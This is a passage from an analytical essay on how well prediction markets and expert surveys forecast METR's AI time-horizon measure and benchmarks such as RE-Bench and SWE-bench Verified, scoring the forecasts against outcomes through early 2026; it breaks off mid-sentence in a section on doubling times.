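Albanie created a Manifold market on whether the trend would break, *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* "SotA" ("state of the art") here means the longest horizon of any model. He set the baseline at 40 minutes, the trend line's value on 24 February 2025. The market would resolve to yes if a model with at least double that horizon, 80 minutes, became publicly accessible in less than 212 days, a deadline he gave as 24 September.

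The deadline applied to public access, not to METR's report. Under the written rules, the market would stay open until 24 October to give METR, or another organisation with an equivalent method, 30 days to measure a late release, but the page showed 31 October as the closing date.

The baseline was originally Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. A trader pointed out that this model was substantially above the trend and suggested asking whether the next one would be above the line too. Albanie agreed and changed the rules. Another trader, Soren, preferred the old version. He argued that if Claude had been far enough above the line, the market would have resolved to yes immediately, although people wanted to know whether a model twice as good would appear within seven months. He was told that the trend would count as broken in that case, and that the market was meant to measure whether the trend broke.

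Soren had a point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon was only 0.44 doublings short of the 80-minute target. At the long-run rate, that gap would have closed by late May, and even one doubling every 16 months would have just about closed it by the deadline. The market could therefore resolve yes without the horizon growing faster than before, as long as Claude's lead over the trend line was real and progress did not nearly stop.

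One trader gave reasons on both sides. In favour, the trader cited METR's finding that progress in 2024–2025 had been much faster than over the whole period, probably in part because newer models spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. The trader added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably belonged to the previous generation in the computing power used to train it, that larger models were already arriving, and that GPT-5 would probably come out within the seven months. The trader also expected the trend to be "super-exponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

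However, the trader noted that METR had tested its results thoroughly within its own method but less thoroughly outside it. Many earlier models had fallen below the trend line, and 2025 models might too. A sufficiently good model could also appear too late for anyone to measure it before the market closed. Overall, the trader thought the probability was well above 50%.

The objection about late measurement applied only to this market. It was reasonable in principle, because METR sometimes takes a long time to measure models. The possibility that new models would fall below the line mattered less than it seems, because only one of them had to reach the target.

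### Albanie's own prediction

In a comment on METR's paper, Albanie predicted that the time horizon would soon rise sharply, and later smoothly, to significantly above the long-run trend. He starts from the premise that the regular maintainers of METR's code work roughly ten times faster than outside contractors. He attributes this gap mainly to the time contractors spend getting to know the project.

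AI models can read such background material far faster than people, but at the time agents usually did not receive the emails, chat discussions, plans and related code that employees learn from. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". He expected companies to overcome obstacles such as information security because doing so would be worthwhile. Agents would then get most of the benefit that people get from onboarding, especially on long tasks, since many valuable ones depend on background knowledge. The sharp rise would level off once agents had absorbed the most useful material.

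Albanie was right about the direction, since every record holder after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well above the long-run line. His comment gave no value or date, so his error can't be measured in doublings. METR's 2025 results also leave his explanation largely untested, because they come from tasks chosen to need little background knowledge. Albanie acknowledged that his claim would not hold if METR's trend were read as a forecast for these tasks alone. Time horizons on them can rise quickly even if agents never read a company's emails. Kwa and colleagues' explanation, that developers were training models to act over many steps, fits the measured rise more directly.

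### The result, and what the 69% is worth

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 51 days after the starting date. METR published its preliminary evaluation the same day, estimating a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, which was above the target. Albanie later noted that the market had resolved to yes based on METR's o3 evaluation, but he did not say when he resolved it.

The market resolved on METR's published figure, so the uncertainty around that figure didn't affect the outcome. It could have mattered otherwise, because METR later reran o3 in different software and got 78 minutes, just below the 80-minute target. Even then, the market would eventually have resolved yes, because Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August were both clearly above 80 minutes.

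A copy of the market page stored on 28 April shows a probability of 69%, although METR's value for o3, the model that satisfied the rules, had been public for 12 days. If the 69% was a current price, traders still saw a 31% chance of a no. If it was a price from before 16 April that nobody had updated, which is plausible in a market that apparently had only 13 traders, it was a real forecast, but of unknown date. Since the event happened, the 69% gets a Brier score of 0.10 and a logarithmic score of −0.37, compared with 0.25 and −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. In neither case do these scores measure how well people could foresee the result on 28 April.

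An earlier purchase recorded on the page, which moved the probability from 52% to 53%, is a better guide. The trader who listed the reasons described Gemini 2.5 as just released, which suggests the discussion took place in late March or early April, before o3. If the purchase dates from the same time, the market's forecast had a Brier score of 0.22 and a logarithmic score of −0.63, hardly better than a coin toss. The forecast was too cautious even on the information available in March, because a new model needed to add only a little to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes.

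The original baseline would have made the market more informative. A model would have needed a horizon of 118 minutes, twice Claude's. Neither o3 nor Grok 4, at 110 minutes, would have met that threshold, and the question would have stayed open until GPT-5 reached 137 minutes in August, about seven weeks before the deadline.

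## The surveys for 2025, which asked about RE-Bench instead

The main survey of forecasts for 2025 had no question on time horizons. AI Digest, a group that explains and demonstrates AI, opened it on 30 November 2024 and closed it on 20 January 2025, about two months before METR introduced the measure. The closest question was about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR also includes in its time-horizon suite. The median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the organisers settled the question at 1.13.

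The forecasters did well on this question. Their success is weaker evidence of how well they would have forecast the time horizon, because a RE-Bench score, unlike a time horizon, has an upper limit.

### Who took part

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked people to record their expectations at a time when many were debating whether AI progress had stalled. Of its eleven optional questions, five were about benchmarks, four were about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one was about AI companies' revenue, and one was about public concern over technology.

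*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part. The organisers recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Some well-known researchers shared their forecasts publicly, which may have brought in their followers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with the organisers, describes the group as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety,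 but the sample does not represent AI researchers in general or the public.

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3 with strong benchmark results. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 afterwards. The later forecasts were generally higher. The organisers also updated the starting scores shown in the survey, so respondents did not all work from the same numbers.

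### RE-Bench: 1.1 forecast, 1.13 reported

The survey asked what the best average score on the original seven RE-Bench tasks would be by 31 December 2025. Each task starts with working code that the agent has to improve, for example by making it run faster or by reducing a model's prediction error. The starting code scores 0 and the experts' reference solution scores 1, so an agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1.

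At the end of 2024, the best score was 0.61, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had 128 separate 30-minute attempts at each task, and only the best one counted. The survey allowed this because the human participants could also check their scores while they worked, but it capped an agent's computing costs at what a person would earn for reaching the same result.

With eight hours per task, the median human expert scored 0.66 and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The median forecast therefore implied that agents would improve from slightly below the median expert to near the top tenth of experts within a year.

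People who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would optimise their models heavily for this kind of task. They also thought the tasks suited the new reasoning models and gave fast feedback. Those who forecast less than 0.9 offered little reasoning, and some called their answer a naive guess. Those in between relied more on past rates of improvement, but extrapolated from them differently and got different answers.

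Some forecasts were higher than seems possible. Epoch AI averaged the survey's estimates of the maximum score on each task, which range from 1.25 to 2.53, and got 1.82. It suspects that respondents who forecast a higher score than this hadn't considered the limit. The survey materials were less definite, giving a maximum of 1.5 to 1.8 for a week's work and about 2.0 with unlimited time. A forecast of 1.9 may therefore have been deliberate, but it required near-perfect results on almost every task.

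The final score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company left out the two tasks that require internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the others.

The missing tasks could have moved the result in either direction. Gemini 3 Pro's score across all seven tasks would have been 0.95 if it had averaged 0.5 on the missing ones, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. The difference of 0.03 between forecast and outcome therefore looks more precise than it is, although the median forecast would have been within 0.15 of the outcome in both hypothetical cases.

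### The same question on Metaculus and Manifold

AI Digest's questions also appeared on Manifold and on Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts. Far fewer people answered the RE-Bench question there, and their forecasts were further from the outcome. A copy of Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* (2024) shows an estimate of 0.93 from 16 forecasters, which was 0.20 too low.

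Ten forecasters in a separate round for Harvard's AI Safety Student Team overestimated the score. According to Metaculus' 2025 version of the question, their median in mid-February was 1.45, with half of their combined probability between 1.20 and 1.65, and the outcome was below that range. On another Metaculus question, 50 forecasters gave a median date of July 2027 for an AI reaching 1.5 on RE-Bench. The Harvard group expected almost the same score a year and a half earlier.

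Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* offered six ranges. This version, which closed in February 2025, had six traders, who could win real money. They gave a 20% probability to the range from 1.0 to 1.2, which contained the outcome, and 28% to the range from 1.2 to 1.4. The market did slightly better than a forecast giving every range the same probability, with a logarithmic score of −1.61 compared with −1.79 and a Brier score of 0.79 compared with 0.83. Its central value was about 1.26, or 0.13 too high.

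### The other four benchmarks

The table compares RE-Bench with the survey's other benchmarks. Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column gives the share of these ranges that contained it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
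| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60–0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues in Python software projects | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 76.5% |

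The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high. Many respondents reasoned that scores rise quickly once a benchmark is partly solved and that companies work hard to do well on this one. But even counting every problem that at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested could solve, the total was only 87%. Some respondents also started from o3's 71.7%, which the organisers did not accept because o3 had five attempts at each problem. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes the same mistake in the scenario *AI 2027*, which expected 85% by the middle of the year, when the best score was 74.5%.

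Forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. The survey gave 35% as the best score so far, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, which the organisers didn't know. If respondents were forecasting the gain in percentage points, the outdated score explains about half of the error. Epoch AI also found that many respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publicising high scores, which might attract scrutiny of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

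Respondents disagreed about whether the remaining problems on OSWorld were ordinary engineering or whether models lacked the necessary visual skills. The result is hard to compare with the starting score because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

The FrontierMath median nearly matched the final result, but it combines two groups that missed in opposite directions. People who answered before o3's announcement had a median below 24%, which o3 exceeded within weeks. Those who answered afterwards had a median somewhat above the final result. Epoch AI thinks they reacted a little too strongly to o3.

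Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the 80% ranges contained the result, about what well-calibrated forecasters would achieve. But this is a weak test of calibration, because all 149 ranges for RE-Bench were checked against a single score and the five benchmark results depend partly on the same models.

### Short and long timelines

Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Across the five benchmarks, the two groups were about equally accurate. The mean accuracy score was −0.014 for the group with shorter timelines and +0.059 for the group with longer timelines. Scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, and higher is better. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time.

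One possible explanation is that the errors cancelled out. Higher forecasts improved accuracy on Cybench and OSWorld, where progress was faster than the median respondent expected, but reduced it on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the top-ranked respondents were too optimistic about benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third, although she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, came 16th and 41st. Compared with other respondents, both did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress.

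*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, suggests that the benchmark results would "naively" put AI on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those with earlier ones, so the comparison gives little reason to favour 2030 over a later year. Someone can also expect high scores soon and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can do in real jobs.

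### Why success on RE-Bench doesn't carry over

Someone who forecasts 88% on a benchmark can be at most 12 points too low. The limit also hides differences between models well before they reach it, as METR's curve illustrates. Take an invented agent with a slope of β = 1 and a benchmark made up entirely of 30-minute tasks. With a time horizon of h hours, the agent's expected score is

score = h / (h + 0.5)

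| 50% time horizon | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 89% |
| 8 hours | 94% |
| 16 hours | 97% |

If a forecaster expects a horizon of 4 hours and the outcome is 16 hours, the horizon forecast is two doublings too low, but the matching benchmark score forecast is only eight points too low. A single doubling from 30 minutes to an hour adds 17 points. Benchmark forecasts therefore test people's expectations better when scores are in the middle of the range. The survey's two largest misses were on Cybench and OSWorld, which both started at 35% or less and had plenty of room to rise.

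RE-Bench scores have a maximum of roughly 1.8 to 2.0, which limits how far a forecast can be too low, much as 100% does for a percentage. A forecast of 1.1 could be too low by at most 0.9. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and has no maximum by definition, although METR needs longer tasks to measure it as it grows.

The two measures also count attempts differently. On most RE-Bench tasks, a model gets credit for the best of many attempts, while in the time-horizon calculation every failed attempt counts against it. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above the median human expert on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people eight hours, but METR put its 50% time horizon at about four hours. A forecaster could therefore predict RE-Bench scores correctly and still have no good basis for predicting how reliable agents would be on long tasks.

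Another question in the survey asked about a quantity without a ceiling, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (a month's revenue multiplied by 12). The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, an error of +0.93 doublings. Only 57.7% of the 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share for any question.

Nearly half of this error may come from the starting value. The survey listed $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates about $6.4 billion for the end of that year. Applying the growth implied by the median forecast to the later figure gives about $21.8 billion, which is still 0.48 doublings too low. The same people came within 0.03 on RE-Bench but were almost a full doubling too low on revenue, which could keep multiplying. Revenue and time horizons can grow for different reasons, so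 we can't tell from this what they would have forecast for METR's measure.

### Other forecasts collected in 2025

METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small survey in 2025, but *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's report on it, describes no question about the time horizon at the end of 2025. The participants were eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that two years would bring as much growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

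The participants then gave new estimates for hypothetical cases. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. A RE-Bench score of 1.4 would have changed their views much less, because many already expected agents to master the benchmark by 2027. One participant put the chance of that score at 50% or higher. METR considers this partial evidence that longer time horizons help predict when AI can automate AI research, but cautions that the sample was small.

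The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the November and December 2025 round, on AI research and development. The report mentions no question on time horizons but gives forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so a few lucky solutions could make a large difference.

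In 2026, the panel did receive a question about year-end time horizons. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's next update came on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and gave 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was an increase of 1.05 doublings, compared with the 1.18 that the median expert expected over a little more than eight months.

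A search of Metaculus found no question about the time horizon at the end of 2025, though it may have missed one. It did find *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved*, which covers only Anthropic models of about the same scale as Claude Opus 4. Forecasters answer it with a date, and the copy of the page consulted shows no estimate, so there is no forecast to compare with METR's year-end values.

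## The market on the best time horizon by February 2026

A Manifold market gave a full set of probabilities for METR's time horizon, which the surveys for 2025 didn't cover. Josh You, a Manifold user, asked what the best time horizon would be among models released by 28 February 2026. Around the start of 2026, traders considered 6 to 8 hours most likely. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR first put at 14.5 hours and later at just under 12. The traders' central estimate was about one doubling too low. It would have been close to the outcome if the deadline had been 31 December.

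### Six answers and their rules

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR* offered six answers, from under 2 hours to 16 hours or more. The correct answer was the range containing the longest 50% time horizon that METR had reported by 30 April 2026 for any model released by 28 February. A comment on the market confirmed that measurements reported after February would count. This gave METR two months to evaluate the last releases, which was usually enough. METR took about two weeks to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, but it didn't report a result for GPT-5.2, released in December, until February.

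The market's rules also required the value to come from the most comprehensive set of tasks for which METR reported a time horizon. This rule became important a month before the deadline, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the enlarged suite and the market switched to the new values. A market tied to the original suite would have had no value for Claude Opus 4.6.

The market probably opened in March or April 2025. Its description lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the leading model, with a time horizon of 59 minutes, which was true only between METR's paper in March and its evaluation of o3 on 16 April.

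Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out almost exactly a year before the deadline, each answer corresponds to a doubling time over that year. The table below gives these doubling times and the width of each range in doublings.

| Answer | Width in doublings | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 1.0 (from 59 min) | more than 12 months |
| 2 to 4 hours | 1.0 | 6 to 12 months |
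| 4 to 6 hours | 0.6 | 4.6 to 6 months |
| 6 to 8 hours | 0.4 | 4 to 4.6 months |
| 8 to 16 hours | 1.0 | 3 to 4 months |
| 16 hours or more | no limit | 3 months or less |

METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives a time horizon of 3.3 hours by February 2026. The four-month doubling time gives 8.0 hours, which is on the boundary between two of the market's answers. Anyone who trusted the four-month figure therefore had little reason to choose "6 to 8 hours" over "8 to 16 hours".

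### What traders said in 2025

No prices from the market's first months appear to survive. A 2025 copy of the Manifold page lacks the probabilities but includes the rules and some of the comments, which show what some traders expected.

The earliest comment that can be dated is about o3. The commenter thought o3's horizon was around 100 minutes but was unsure which value to use for the market. METR had also said that o3's horizon on HCAST, which makes up most of the suite, was 1.8 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, which would give 106 minutes. Both figures were at most a fifth of a doubling above METR's published value of 92 minutes.

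In October 2025 or earlier, another trader called 6 to 8 hours "the obvious bet to make based on current trends", and had also placed what they called contrarian orders on longer horizons. If horizons doubled every four months, they would reach 9.3 hours by the end of February starting from o3, or 7.3 hours starting from GPT-5. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, gives less than 5 hours from either model, so the "obvious" bet required much faster growth than that trend.

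One of the large orders offered 10,000 mana, Manifold's play currency, for "yes" shares in "16 hours or more" at a price of 30%. Another offered 25,000 mana for "no" shares at 29%, apparently on the same answer. The two orders were about equally large because "no" shares cost more than "yes" shares at these prices. At 30%, 10,000 mana buys about 33,300 "yes" shares, each of which pays 1 mana if the answer is right. A trader taking the other side has to put up the remaining 0.70 mana per share, or about 23,300 mana in total.

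The two orders could therefore have filled each other almost completely, at a price near 30%. This is the only evidence of an early probability, and it is weak. The trader who announced the first order explained that such orders usually offer other people a better price than the market. That suggests most other traders put the probability of 16 hours below 30%.

The guess in another comment was 24 hours. Reaching that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would have required a doubling every 80 days. The guess was one doubling above METR's final figure of 11 hours 59 minutes, a slightly larger error than that of the market's later central estimate, which was too low.

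Bets on 16 hours or more also depended on which tasks METR used. One trader pointed out that even METR's composite agent, which combined the best results of all models, reached only 16 hours, and only after METR removed a few faulty tasks. To reach 16 hours on the original suite, a single model would therefore have had to match the composite. The bet became more realistic in January 2026, when METR added long tasks.

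The most accurate public extrapolation from spring 2025 came from outside the market, in a comment on the forum post *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*. The commenter noted that o3 had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, which would reach 16 hours in another year if it doubled every 3.5 months. The commenter expected the horizon on well-defined tasks to keep doubling every three to four months, because AI companies can train models on tasks that a program can score. That rate implies a horizon of about 9 to 17 hours for models released by the end of February 2026. A doubling time of exactly 3.5 months gives 11.9 hours, almost the same as METR's final figure.

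The agreement is this close partly by luck, because METR's estimates are so uncertain. Still, the comment shows that a forecaster in April 2025 could reach the right range by assuming that the previous year's fast growth would continue.

### The prices around the turn of the year

The most useful surviving copy of the market is undated, but its prices indicate roughly when it was made. Traders gave only 1% to the two answers below 4 hours, which suggests that they already knew METR's value for Claude Opus 4.5, published on 19 December. They still gave 25% to the 4–6 hour answer, which would make little sense after 4 February, when METR reported 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2. The prices therefore date from between three and ten weeks before the deadline. By then 67 people had traded.

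| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 0.4% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 0.6% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 25% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 57% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 13% |
| 16 hours or more | 4% |

The outcome was in the range from 8 to 16 hours, so the logarithmic score is ln 0.13 = −2.04. For the Brier score, only four of the six answers matter:

0.87² + 0.57² + 0.25² + 0.04² ≈ 1.15

An even spread, with one sixth on each answer, would have scored −1.79 and 0.83. The traders did worse than this on both measures.

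The even spread is also a weak baseline, which makes the traders' result look worse. It gives a third of the probability to answers below 4 hours, which Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon had already ruled out. An even spread over the four remaining answers would have scored −1.39 and 0.75.

Even that improved baseline depends on where You drew the boundaries between answers. An even spread treats the range from 8 to 16 hours and the range from 6 to 8 hours as equally likely, although the first covers a full doubling and the second covers less than half of one. If You had split the wider range in two, an even spread over the resulting seven answers would have given 29% instead of 17% to a horizon between 8 and 16 hours. The follow-up market, Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR*, does have a boundary at 12 hours. METR's correction of Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 11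 hours 59 minutes would have changed the answer there, because the corrected figure is one minute below that boundary.

A central estimate avoids much of this problem. If the probability between 6 and 8 hours is spread evenly on a log scale, the traders' median was about 6.8 hours. Its error was +0.8 doublings against METR's corrected value and +1.1 against the original one.

This median implies surprisingly slow growth. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching 6.8 hours by 28 February, 96 days later, would take about half a doubling. That corresponds to a doubling time of 196 days, close to METR's long-run trend. The record had doubled every 119 days on average over the previous nine months, and at that pace it would have reached 8.4 hours by the deadline.

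The traders' favourite, 6 to 8 hours, can reasonably be defended. New models set the records, and the last record before a deadline usually comes some time before it. For a model released in early February, the pace of 2025 gives 7.4 hours and the long-run trend gives 6.1 hours, both within that range. Traders may also have expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be a lucky outlier that its successors would only slightly surpass.

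The more serious mistake was the narrow spread. Traders gave only 17% to a horizon of 8 hours or more, although 8 hours was just 0.73 doublings above the existing record. Claude Opus 4.5 had raised the record by more than that in one step, and METR had published that result only weeks earlier. Measurement error alone should have made traders more cautious. The error bars for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) urged readers to take seriously, ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Traders were forecasting a future estimate with similar noise, yet they put 57% of the probability on a range two hours wide.

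The traders gave the correct answer a 13% chance. That counts against their probabilities in this market, but one miss doesn't show that they were badly calibrated.

### How firm Claude Opus 4.6's value is

On 20 February, METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, which set a new record with an estimated time horizon of 14.5 hours. akimakimov (2026) noted in *AGI Progress Journal* the same day that this was more than twice GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on the same day as Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 6.5 hours and so didn't improve on GPT-5.2 by METR's measure.

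On 3 March, METR corrected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, lowering it by about 17% to 11 hours 59 minutes. The original and corrected estimates fall in the same answer range, though the original was only 0.14 doublings below the range's upper limit of 16 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 would have landed in the range traders thought most likely if METR had used only its private tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen them during training. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. With that result, the traders' probabilities would have received a logarithmic score of −0.56 and a Brier score of 0.27, both very good.

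Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, whose five remaining tasks in the enlarged suite are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt on three of these tasks and in 86% on the fourth. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising code, so METR considers the RE-Bench scores legitimate. It suspects the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

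That seems the best reading, and the market's rules called for the most comprehensive set of tasks anyway. Still, whether the traders' favourite answer was right depended on only four or five tasks.

The estimate also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR treated Claude Opus 4.6 as having solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though these hypothetical results were better than the real ones. Nine hours would still have been in the correct range. METR's alternative curves give values for Claude Opus 4.6 that differ by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 hours by that factor gives 8.

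Claude Opus 4.6's results on long tasks suggest that it really had improved. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's essay, METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Even if the 14 included all five RE-Bench tasks, it solved nine others.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish even models of obviously different ability, and questions whether Claude Opus 4.6 could be a year ahead of the trend. The objection has some merit over short periods, like the one between the traders' forecasts and the deadline, but it doesn't change who won the market.

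Traders took a while to settle on the answer even after METR's evaluation. A later copy of the Manifold page includes a comment from an automated trader that bought "8 to 16 hours" when "16 hours or more" was still at 25%. The trader noted that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extended to 98 hours but that only the central estimate counted. The longer answer could win only if METR revised its method sharply upwards or another model released in February passed 16 hours. Someone asked about xAI's Grok 4.20. When the copy was saved, the market gave "8 to 16 hours" a 92% chance and "16 hours or more" a 7% chance. These prices should not count as forecasts, because METR had already published the result.

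No surviving copy appears to show You's formal resolution, but under the market's rules the correct answer was almost certainly 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was still METR's top model on 20 March. METR added two more models before the cut-off, GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April. The longest horizons were still around 12 hours in April, according to the description of another market, Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6's METR 50% time horizon*. The next record, Claude Mythos Preview's, appeared on METR's page on 8 May, eight days after the cut-off.

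### What a year-end deadline would have changed

You's market was about 28 February, but its prices imply a rough value for 31 December. If horizons grew steadily from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes on 24 November to the traders' median of 6.8 hours on 28 February, they would have been about 5.5 hours at the end of the year. The table compares this value with the possible year-end outcomes and also shows the error of a forecaster who assumed that the record would stay at 4 hours 49 minutes.

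| Question | Outcome | Market's implied value | Error in doublings | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon reported by 31 December | 4 h 49 min | 5.5 h | −0.2 | 0 |
| Best model released by 31 December, first value | 6.6 h | 5.5 h | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Best model released by 31 December, after the correction | 5.9 h | 5.5 h | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Best model released by 28 February, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | 6.8 h | +0.8 | +1.3 |

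Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected value of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, which is consistent with the size of METR's correction. All three year-end errors are smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. With a year-end deadline, the verdict would have been "about right" instead of "clearly too low".

If both of the market's dates had been two months earlier, it would have covered models released by 31 December and used METR's values as of 28 February. GPT-5.2 would have won with 6.6 hours, in the range from 6 to 8. METR's correction three days later moved GPT-5.2 into the range from 4 to 6 hours, so the winning range would have depended on a few days. Traders' scores on such a market can't be calculated, because with an earlier deadline they would presumably have put less on 6 to 8 hours and more on 4 to 6. Even for the actual deadline at the end of February, they gave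 the two ranges a combined probability of 82%.

The good year-end result is less impressive than it seems, because the prices date from after 19 December, when traders already knew the longest horizon that METR would report in 2025. METR also said in its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, that evaluations of other recent models were still under way. For the end of 2025, the main thing left to forecast was GPT-5.2's measurement. The traders' implied value was 0.2 doublings closer to that measurement than an assumption of no change, which is too small a difference to mean much.

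The record rose more by the end of February, and the traders' forecast was half a doubling closer to it than an assumption of no change, though they still expected too small a rise. Professional researchers also underestimated that winter's models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2's coding version as significantly better than expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 as exceeding expectations again. It describes doublings roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, followed by a large but unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026.

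Bold forecasters do better relative to cautious ones if the deadline falls just after that jump rather than just before it. The trader who guessed 24 hours would have been about two doublings too high for models released by the end of December, but was only one doubling too high for those released by the end of February. The February deadline was set long before anyone knew about Claude Opus 4.6, so the poor score on this market is fair. It covers forecasts of early 2026 made when the reported record for 2025 was already known, and can't replace the missing prices from spring and summer 2025.

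## Two markets whose answers depended on wording

Prices from autumn 2025 survive for a smaller Manifold market on how fast the time horizon would grow, rather than how long it would get. In October, traders put the chance of a slowdown at about 80%. That figure isn't a clear forecast of slower progress, because traders disagreed about what would count as a slowdown, and at least one thought it had already happened. Another small market, written before METR introduced the time horizon, also had to be reinterpreted later, but its answer is the same under every plausible reading.

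### Had growth already slowed?

In the Manifold market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, the user plex asked whether the doubling time would exceed six months "for at least a 4 month period before 2026". plex's premise was that the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four around the end of 2024. Growth might return to its old rate if reasoning models had caused the drop, or stay fast if AI was speeding up research engineering.

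The question didn't specify how to calculate a doubling time. One trader, Usaar33, took two record models and the time between them. o3 came out on 16 April with a horizon of 92 minutes, and GPT-5 followed 113 days later with 137 minutes:

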